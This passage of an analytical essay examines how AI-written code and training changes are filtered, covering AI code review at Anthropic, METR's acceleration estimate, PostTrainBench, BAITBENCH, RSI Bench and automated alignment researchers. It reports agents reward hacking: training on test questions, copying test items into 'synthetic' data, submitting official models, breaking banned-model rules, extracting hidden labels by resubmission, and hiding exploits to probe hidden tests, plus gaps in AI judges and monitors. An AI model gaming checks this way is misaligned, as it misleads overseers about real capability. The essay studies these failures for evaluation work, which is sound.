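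The reviewer may also examine code outside the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team found a reviewer spending most of its effort on existing code. Some of the flaws found there are worth knowing about, but a large codebase has an almost endless number of them, and a reviewer that blocks a merge over them rejects a change for flaws that were already there.

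The Claude Code reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The cap limits selection pressure, because a bad change gets fewer chances to pass by luck. It also limits damage to good code, because agents tend to edit it when asked to fix it, as the experiment with faultless pull requests showed. The cap is less effective if the author opens a new pull request with nearly the same code.

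InfoQ also reports that the team says it still lacks one of the controls it wants. Whatever that control is, a random audit would also help. People would review a small random sample of the changes that no person had approved, without knowing the AI reviewer's verdict. The results could be used to estimate how many false approvals never lead to a revert, and repeating the audit every few months would show whether precision falls as the volume of changes grows.

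### Testing the reviewer on past incidents

When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases that it uses to measure its AI reviewer. According to paddo, the team drops any alteration to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score on this set. These cases are changes the reviewer wrongly approved in practice, which makes them better evidence than bugs invented for a test.

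But the set contains only bugs that caused trouble and were traced to a particular change, so it is a poor test of how well the reviewer catches harm that builds up slowly. Many cases also come from code that older models wrote. Wu told Willison that the team runs the whole set on each new model to make sure it is strictly better than the old one before making the switch. If the new model also writes the code, it may make mistakes that are not yet in the set.

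Wu also said that people and Claude reviewed the same changes for months, and that people then stopped reviewing files where Claude was "catching 100% of the issues". Comparing the two first was sensible, but a perfect record on 100 known issues is still compatible with missing about 3% of such issues, and known issues don't include bugs that both Claude and the human reviewers missed. Once people stop reviewing a file, the comparison ends, and new evidence about how well Claude reviews it comes mainly from incidents.

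### One model as author and reviewer

paddo's main objection to the process is that every reviewer is a version of Claude. Claude might favour its own code over equally good code from another author, a bias known as self-preference. Or it might judge all authors alike but miss mistakes because it shares the author's blind spots.

The fresh context should help with bias that comes from the author's reasoning, as it did in the essay-revision experiment with GPT-3.5, but it cannot remove a blind spot that both agents acquired from the same training.

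Parallel reviewers have the same limitation. If each agent has an independent 40% chance of finding each bug, five agents will together find 92% of them. If Claude always finds the same 40% of bugs and always misses the rest, five agents will still find only 40%. The vote that follows can remove false alarms but can't add a bug that no agent reported, and voters who share a mistaken belief about the code may reject a correct finding.

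To see how often this happens, paddo looked through five weeks of logs from a setup in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews code after Claude. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of the 51 such reviews in the logs, and a serious one in 29. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files.

These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious finding. Some code changed between the two reviews, so the second model may have found bugs that were not there when Claude reviewed it. Claude also decided which of the findings were real. The results were not compared with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

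paddo's tests of models as authors give stronger evidence of blind spots. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol repeatedly left out an instruction meant for users, but Claude Sonnet never did in 80 runs. On one task, every model from every company failed. Running the same model again therefore often repeats its mistakes, and switching to another model often helps, but not always. The AI judges of competition mathematics also shared many of their errors.

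None of this separates self-preference from shared blind spots, which call for different remedies. One way to tell them apart would be to have another model rewrite faulty Claude code in that model's style while keeping the bug. If Claude then caught the bug, it had missed it before because the code was in Claude's own familiar style. If Claude still missed it, the cause would be a blind spot, and only a different reviewer or a better test would help.

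Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* cites a comparison of four AI review tools in which 93.4% of the 617 flagged locations were flagged by only one tool. This suggests that different reviewers notice very different things, which would support using several, but it may also mean that many of the flags were false alarms. If all 617 were real bugs, and the tools found bugs independently and at equal rates, each tool would have found only about 4% of the bugs in the code, and the four together would have missed more than 80%. The low overlap probably reflects a mixture of false alarms, tools that specialise and bugs that no tool found.

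The rate of false alarms is uncertain. Anthropic reported in March that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, while Claude rejected about a quarter of the second model's findings in paddo's logs. Anthropic's figure applies to findings that had already passed verification. It also depends on engineers marking wrong findings, which some will not do if ignoring the finding or making a harmless edit is quicker.

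An author's description of a change can also influence an AI reviewer, as when the judge in ImpossibleBench accepted agents' excuses for their exploits. On the Claude Code team, authors sometimes produce a separate explanation of a complex pull request to help other people review it. But if an agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation will repeat the misunderstanding. A developer can easily measure the description's effect by giving the reviewer the same code several times with a neutral description, a confident one and none. If the findings differ more across descriptions than across identical runs, the description is influencing the verdict.

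### AI review at other companies

Many organisations have a similar arrangement with fewer safeguards. In a survey by the publication LeadDev, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents had written. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code reviewer and benefits if companies worry about agents that review their own work, so the 47% is best treated as a rough indication.

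In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it, though 58% said they understood a change's intent but not every detail. Some 74% said that a person always or usually checks what the AI review tool flags. Checking these flags catches false alarms, but not bugs that the tool missed.

Few of these organisations could tell whether their AI reviewers work. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said it tracked spending on AI tokens and 24% said it tracked no review metrics. The Claude Code team's use of reverts and incidents is unusually good practice by that standard.

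When companies do publish results, the mix of changes often makes them hard to interpret. Scott reports in a news brief that AI-approved pull requests at the software company Intercom ship five times faster than others and need fewer reverts. Intercom uses a risk score to choose who reviews each pull request, so the AI probably receives the safer changes.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

A change to training code can be free of bugs and still fail to improve the model. The best public evidence on whether Anthropic's changes improve its models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

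Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but considers this very uncertain.

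Progress at this rate would be hard to explain if most of the changes Anthropic adopted only looked good, but it does not require a very precise filter. The filter in the earlier example approved 28.5 good changes and 14 bad ones. With that mix, the pipeline would still improve as long as the average bad change hurt it less than twice as much as the average good change helped. Progress could therefore accelerate even if a third of the adopted changes were bad, though it would be faster without them.

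The estimated acceleration depends on the method, and other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of the public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders can't test those models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case.

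Benchmark scores are also not fully independent of the filters. Developers use benchmarks to choose between training methods, so the scores are subject to the optimizer's curse. This matters less for an index that combines many benchmarks than for a single benchmark, but METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

The finding applies mainly to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Filters are also easiest to build for these tasks, because a program can check the result. The acceleration is good evidence that Anthropic's pipeline adopts changes that help with this kind of work, but weaker evidence about qualities that are harder to check, such as whether a model's code will be easy to maintain. People still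 make many of the important choices. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon.

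## Agents that train models for a benchmark score

A coding agent's changes usually affect later models indirectly. Developers can also give an agent a model to train. The filter is then usually a benchmark score, which the agent can often check as it works.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base language model into a useful assistant. Each run pairs one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with one of seven benchmarks. The agent has ten hours on one H100 graphics processor and must find its own training data and write its own training code. The benchmarks cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), science questions (GPQA), short Python functions (HumanEval), creative writing, medical conversations and function calling (BFCL), in which a model must turn a request into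 a correctly formatted command with exactly the right values.

The agent is not allowed to train on test questions, alter the evaluation script or submit a different model. An AI judge, GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run, and any run it flags for cheating gets the base model's score. The final score is not an independent check, because the agent is allowed to look at the benchmark's questions and run the evaluation script throughout the ten hours. Rank and colleagues nevertheless describe the score as coming from a held-out test set.

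In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' official instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. Agents had improved quickly from the 9.9% scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released the previous September.

Much of the gain came from the function-calling benchmark. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training. If function calling is left out and the other six benchmarks keep their relative weights, Opus 4.6 averages 18.9% and the untrained models with examples average 19.4%. The judge's penalties can't fully explain this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the judge never flagged, averages 18.3%. Outside function calling, the agents added little that prompting could not, although a trained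 model doesn't need examples in every prompt.

### Runs that broke the rules

When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination (training on test material). MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and stated in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into a script of supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case changed only the function names, by adding a suffix. Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria for the medical benchmark and wrote training data to match them. In another run, after its own training attempts failed, it submitted the official version of the model and explained this in the code.

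Other violations may have been mistakes, though such mistakes inflate a score as much as deliberate exploits do. The function-calling dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it with three of the four base models. The same agent also broke a ban on using OpenAI's models to write training data. It had acknowledged the ban after two and a half hours but broke it around the seventh hour, when the rule was probably no longer in the text it could read.

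Rank and colleagues note that the highest-scoring agent, Opus 4.6, also had the most flags, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their counts only weakly support this. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%. Kimi K2.5 had an average score of only 10.3%, but it broke the rules on four benchmarks in 28 runs, so its rate was also at least 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

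An average rate can also hide a task on which an agent nearly always cheats. Eight of the 12 flags for Opus 4.6 were on HumanEval, and none of those eight involved the base model SmolLM3. Opus 4.6 had nine HumanEval runs with the other three base models, so if each flag came from a separate run, the judge flagged eight of those nine.

### The reliability of the judge

Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss contamination or see it where there is none, but they give no error rates. Many of the violations they quote were easy to catch because a comment in the code described them, so we can't tell much from them about how often the judge catches contamination that an agent has not labelled.

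The judge's instructions cover test data and forbidden models, but they omit the ban on using OpenAI's models and the rule against altering the evaluation script. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with a different conversation format from the one the script used. It then changed the model's configuration so that the script would treat it as another type of model and switch formats. The judge's instructions do not clearly forbid this trick, which the agent disclosed in its final message.

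Studying a test is hard to distinguish from training on it. The instructions allow an agent to view the test questions and train on similar data that does not overlap with them. Opus 4.6 examined the function-calling questions its model got wrong and generated training data aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. Researchers ordinarily do this with a development set, which they use to guide their work, but here the same questions also determined the final score.

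Resetting a cheating run to the base model's score is a mild penalty. Suppose an agent that averages 21.6% honestly could submit the official models instead, which average 51.1%. If the judge catches it, it scores 7.5%. Cheating would raise the agent's expected score unless the judge caught at least 68% of attempts. Below that detection rate, if a developer trained agents on these scores, the training would favour cheating. An agent whose honest attempts have all failed, as Kimi K2.5's had, would lose almost nothing by being caught.

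### Honest gains on one ability

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the base model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. This is the most impressive result in the paper, but it needs some caution because the agent had often trained models on that benchmark's test questions. The agent averaged 30.8% over its 12 function-calling runs, about what four runs near 89% and eight at the base models' 1.5% would give.

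An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for the official version. A third case is much weaker evidence. An agent's version of Gemma scored 33% on GPQA and the official one scored 31%, but with 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and Rank and colleagues picked this run out of many.

Even if the agent reached 89% without cheating, its model may be a poor replacement for Google's. Google's team had to produce a model that could hold a conversation, reason, write code, use many languages and behave safely. The agent had ten hours to improve one score, so working on other abilities was useful only if they also helped with function calling. A filter that measures one ability therefore selects for narrow changes, even when the test is sound and nobody cheats.

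A held-out test of function calling would not expose this problem, because the model has become better at function calling, so the independent check has to measure other abilities. Rank and colleagues evaluated each trained model only on its target benchmark, so their results do not show whether it got worse at other tasks. They expect such a model to be less general, which is plausible because training on one task often weakens performance on others (catastrophic forgetting). Running each finished model on the other six benchmarks would measure any loss, and the scripts already exist.

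The agent's model could be much worse overall even if training erased none of its existing abilities. If the seven benchmarks counted equally, an average deficit of 3.7 points on the other six would cancel its 22-point lead in function calling. The base version of Gemma solves 6% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems even with examples in the prompt, while the official models average 87%. Training on function calls alone is unlikely to close much of that gap. A developer who needs a model only for function calls might still be right to prefer the agent's version, so whether accepting it is a false approval depends on the intended use.

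### Shortcuts in the data

In PostTrainBench, most violations involved test material that the rules told agents not to train on. *BAITBENCH* instead plants shortcuts in the data given to the agent. The agent builds a predictor from a table of numbers and tries to improve its score on a public test. A second test, hidden from the agent, does not contain the shortcut.

In the first of its three tasks, rows come in groups, as rows from the same user would. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a group's typical value in addition to learning the general rule. In the second, each row of the public test has near-copies in the training data, and an agent can copy their answers. In the third, the labels are random, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%.

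The 57.1% cheating rate mentioned earlier is the share of verdicts from two AI judges that classified a run as reward hacking. It combines runs with two sets of instructions.

| Verdicts of reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|
| Told only to improve the score | 60.2% |
| Also warned against invalid shortcuts | 54.0% |
| Task with shared groups | 82.5% |
| Task with near-copies | 72.5% |
| Task with random labels | 16.3% |

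Most of the warning's effect came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, though this could be noise. Small preliminary experiments on other datasets had suggested that telling agents to log their experiments would stop the cheating. In the main tasks, agents already kept logs, and asking them to assess whether each entry was valid made no difference. The judges found reward hacking in 40 of 71 runs with this request and 35 of 63 without it.

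The 54.0% is a better measure of misbehaviour than the 57.1% because the warning removes an excuse. An agent told only to improve a public score has some excuse for using every pattern in the data, and looking up a group's typical value is a sensible method if future data will come from the same groups. For example, a shop that wants to predict spending by its existing customers should use their past spending. Most agents also seemed to know what they were doing, since six of the seven showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking.

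The random-label task shows how far selection alone can inflate a score. Its smallest version has a public test of 20 rows. If an agent tried 150 sets of random guesses, the best set would average about 79% on that test and 50% on the hidden one. No single guess involves cheating, which may be why the judges found this task harder to judge. One counted 11.7% of runs as reward hacking and the other 21.0%.

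Over all tasks, the two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from another company gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. This is encouraging for AI judges, but these judges could see the hidden-test scores. On the first two tasks, every run that a judge counted as reward hacking had a worse hidden score than public score, usually by a large margin. PostTrainBench's judge did not have the hidden scores and had to find contamination by reading code, which is much harder.

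### Strategies that agents did not try

A benchmark can filter only the models that an agent trains, and agents try a narrow range of methods. Rank and colleagues found that every agent mainly used supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with a simple check for correct answers as the reward.

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They distinguished changes of strategy, such as a new training algorithm or source of data, from changes of execution, such as adjusted settings or a bug fix. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts (2.1%) involved a change of strategy. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually updated all of a model's parameters, while Codex usually trained only a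 small set of them.

Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and an AI evaluator that diagnosed its models on request. With these additions, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model on three benchmarks with one base model, up from 48.6%. Without the evaluator, it closed 56.8%, so the evaluator's advice seems to have helped. The improved agent also used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens, which may account for some of the gain.

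The agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution, including changes to settings and output formats, but none of the 21 about strategy, such as adding a reinforcement learning stage. According to the journal, supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping on HumanEval. The agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it, and instead produced 14 supervised fine-tuning variants in a row.

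At least some of these refusals were probably false rejections. In another experiment, a person told the agent partway through a run to switch strategy. This led to higher scores on all three benchmarks, by as much as 17.4 points, than letting the agent continue on its own from the same point with the same remaining budget. The person may have chosen better strategies than the evaluator did, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 21 suggestions would have worked. But selecting by benchmark score would not have revealed the missed opportunity, because the 14 models to choose from were similar.

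Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for the intervention experiments because they had found the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 less reliable in preliminary runs. The newer models' results varied widely or their training data included test material. Contamination therefore continued in models later than those Rank and colleagues tested in March.

### Hidden tests and judgment

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 45 tasks from across AI development, each giving the agent a working baseline to improve. The agent can check its progress with a validation script, but its score comes from a hidden test. Before Scale accepts a task, agents try to break its grader, and Scale treats any exploit that works as a defect to fix.

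The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a theoretical best the agent closes. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. These gains are much less likely than PostTrainBench's to come from memorised test questions, though Yi and Gosai still list taking shortcuts among the agents' common failures. The theoretical best is not always achievable, so a score of 29.7% does not mean that the agent did 30% as well as a human researcher could.

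Even with a hidden test, an evaluator has to decide how to treat runs in which it detects cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops those 20 tasks.

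Some parts of a pipeline have no obvious score to filter on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If that is typical, almost any AI-written evaluation that passed a filter would be a false approval. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so there is reason to be cautious about letting an AI reviewer approve work that depends on judgment.

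## Automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Much of their work is thinking of a training method, trying it and measuring the result, which agents can now do largely on their own. In two 2026 studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, teams of Claude agents did this work. The filter was a single score in the April study and had several parts in the August study.

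### Performance gap recovered

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave the agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, and the aim is for the stronger model to outperform its teacher. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On the main dataset, the student learned to predict which of two chat replies was better.

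The score was *performance gap recovered* (PGR). Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy, C the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and M its accuracy after training with the proposed method. Then PGR = (M − W)/(C − W). If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that raises the student's score to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their results and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

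The 0.97 is the filter's own score, so it isn't an independent check. The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods.

### Disqualified entries

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a second dataset, where the student judged answers to math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a third dataset, about whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the results.

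Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring system. An agent would change its prediction for one example, resubmit, and see whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of, which would barely affect the score on a large test. But with unlimited submissions, the same trick could reveal every label in a 1,000-item test after about 1,000 submissions. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

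According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries of this kind, so the known exploits do not explain the 0.97. New test questions would not have been enough to catch them. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test questions that were harder or came from a different source; the most common answer to a hard problem, for example, is often right too.

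### Transfer to new tasks and to production

The agents had developed their methods on the chat data, so the researchers used mathematics and coding as a further check. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The researchers could adjust its settings for each dataset but could not change the method itself, so these results are good evidence that it relied on more than the quirks of the chat test. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

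The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure and found no statistically significant improvement. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78, and report that it gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation. If the second account is right, the researchers never reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic also cautions that the trial tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way.

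Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's preferences before training. In the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, because they tried only a forced choice between two answers. The method that failed on coding had a similar weakness, because it depended on the student's untrained predictions, which were poor for code. Both methods needed a condition that the chat data happened to meet. Reviewers who see a score from only one dataset cannot tell such a method from one that works more widely.

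### The parts of the August filter

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked the agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known faults in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

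Before training a model, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, data and settings. The system froze the paper before any results existed, so the agent could not later change what it said it had set out to test. Medical researchers register trials in advance for the same reason. Someone could still pick the luckiest of 150 methods, but freezing the papers leaves a record of the other 149, which a reader needs to judge how much luck was involved.

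A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained the target model on text from Claude or another larger model, because the target could then improve by copying a better-behaved model, without a new method. A second monitor compared the paper with the code. Any later edit to the code needed new approval. As on the Claude Code team, the author and the reviewer were the same model, so they may have shared blind spots.

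Each agent submitted the trained model itself, and a separate evaluator tested it on three to five benchmarks. Agents knew the benchmarks' names and their own scores but never saw the test questions. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the scores and used a capability check to reject models that had become much worse at general tasks.

The agents had no access to two further measures. One was a hidden benchmark for each fault, stored under a user account that the agents could not read. The other was a behavioural audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the target model to provoke the fault. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, the researchers did not use the audit results to select anything.

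### How the geometric mean treats a neglected benchmark

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. Going from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three shares (the cube root of their product), or zero if any share is zero or negative.

The first three rows of the table are invented. The other two come from a sycophancy experiment in which Chen and colleagues restricted one team to supervised fine-tuning and let another use any permitted method. Chen and colleagues give the shares for two of the three benchmarks, and the third can be calculated from the overall score.

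| Method | Share of gap closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even improvement | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One benchmark neglected | 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| One benchmark unchanged | 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Best with fine-tuning only | 37.0%, 1.1%, about 2% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Best with any method | 67.7%, 33.3%, about 8% | 36% | 26.4% |

The fine-tuning method scores about a sixth as well as the unrestricted one under the geometric mean. It would score a bit over a third as well under an ordinary average, which is higher because most of the method's gain came from one benchmark.

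Because the score is a geometric mean, doubling the share on any one of three benchmarks raises it by 26%, whether the share goes from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 90%. The first doubling is usually much easier, so an agent gains most by improving on its weakest benchmark.

This strictness causes false rejections. A method that nearly eliminates two forms of a fault scores zero if it leaves a third unchanged, even though a developer might want to combine it with another method. Noise can also cause them, since a method with no real effect on one benchmark will fall below the baseline about half the time. When Chen and colleagues later scored ten faults together, they replaced the plain geometric mean with the geometric mean over only the faults that improved, multiplied by the share of faults that improved.

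### Room for harm within the limits

The capability check used 300 questions from MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval (a test of whether a model follows precise instructions). It rejected a model only if the 95% confidence interval for one of its scores lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

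Instruction-following got worse with all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. These drops passed because the confidence intervals overlapped, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between two scores is statistically significant. An ordinary significance test would detect drops of about 8 or 9 points or more here, so it would probably have flagged all five. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that the methods worked "while preserving general capability". The later version changed this to "largely preserving", which is closer to the evidence.

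A similar problem arose with refusals. In two week-long runs on larger models, of 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. An extra check rejected models that refused harmless requests more often than before. In the 32-billion run, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety gap but failed this check, while the best one that passed closed 22%. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved refusals. Without the check, the filter would have chosen the 48% submission, which scored higher partly because it refused more often.

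Even the winner had an average refusal rating of 1.047, slightly above the limit of 1.024, and passed only because its confidence interval reached down to the limit. When agents can try hundreds of candidates, a filter that allows for measurement error will tend to admit changes that use up the allowance. A stricter limit would reduce this harm but also reject more good methods by chance.

### Results on the hidden benchmarks and audits

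For all ten faults, the method with the highest score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no real effect, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The result is strong evidence that the filter selected for real improvements, though beating an untrained model is an easy test. Some hidden benchmarks were also similar to the ones the agents optimised. For power seeking, for instance, the hidden benchmark used different games from the same collection.

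From the leading methods for each fault, Chen and colleagues picked the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark and used it to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains held up, but the largest model had about 14 billion parameters, so the test covers a modest range of sizes. Because the team chose these methods partly by their hidden benchmark scores, the audits are the better independent check. In the audits, the methods made models safer than the untrained versions for almost every fault and conversation length.

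The audits also show how much the last part of the search achieved. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods that passed the capability check and scored above zero, then audited four from different parts of the ranking.

| Position in the ranking | Audit rating for deception | Audit rating for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
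| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings are safer. Almost all the benefit came from moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, with little or none from moving further up to the top. For deception, the method near the bottom made the model worse than no training, even though its score was above zero.

One explanation is that the best methods had begun to improve things that the benchmarks measured but the audit did not. Chen and colleagues also suggest that small models may not be able to get much safer, or that gains continue too slowly to detect with four methods per fault. If model size is the limit, the filter is fine and a larger model will show further gains, but if the benchmarks are the limit, a developer who keeps searching is wasting effort.

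An additional experiment on sycophancy fits the worry about benchmarks. When the researchers required agents to propose more novel methods, the best filter score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning model did worse in the audit than the original winner and only slightly better than the untrained model. When they added the same requirement for power seeking, the best filter score stayed at 41%, but the winner was much safer in the audit. Chance may explain some of this, since there was only one run of each kind, but the filter score would not have predicted the audit result in either case.

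### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that uses only one benchmark. A team working on prompt injection optimised for the Open Prompt Injection benchmark, and its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the other two benchmarks in the full filter, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. This method would therefore have scored zero under the geometric mean.

The paper presents this as a failure to generalise, but the method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, InjecAgent, which tests prompt injection in models that use tools. A developer who relied on that benchmark alone would have concluded that the method generalised well. An independent check that is completely hidden from the agents can still miss a narrow method if the check resembles the benchmark they optimised.

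A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a more consistent result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised different benchmarks and together trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark. On the measures that a team had not optimised, its winning method's average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single jailbreak benchmark largely rewards refusal. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the most extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless prompts. PostTrainBench's single scores could not have shown a loss like this.

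### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while an agent could see which benchmark was keeping its score low and try again. The filter is especially hard to pass on a first attempt, because one unchanged benchmark or one failed capability test reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field, and people at leading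 AI companies would have had more time and resources.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse inflates it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The frozen papers and the hidden benchmark do not remove this bias from the filter score, though results on the hidden benchmark show that luck alone cannot explain the agents' figure.

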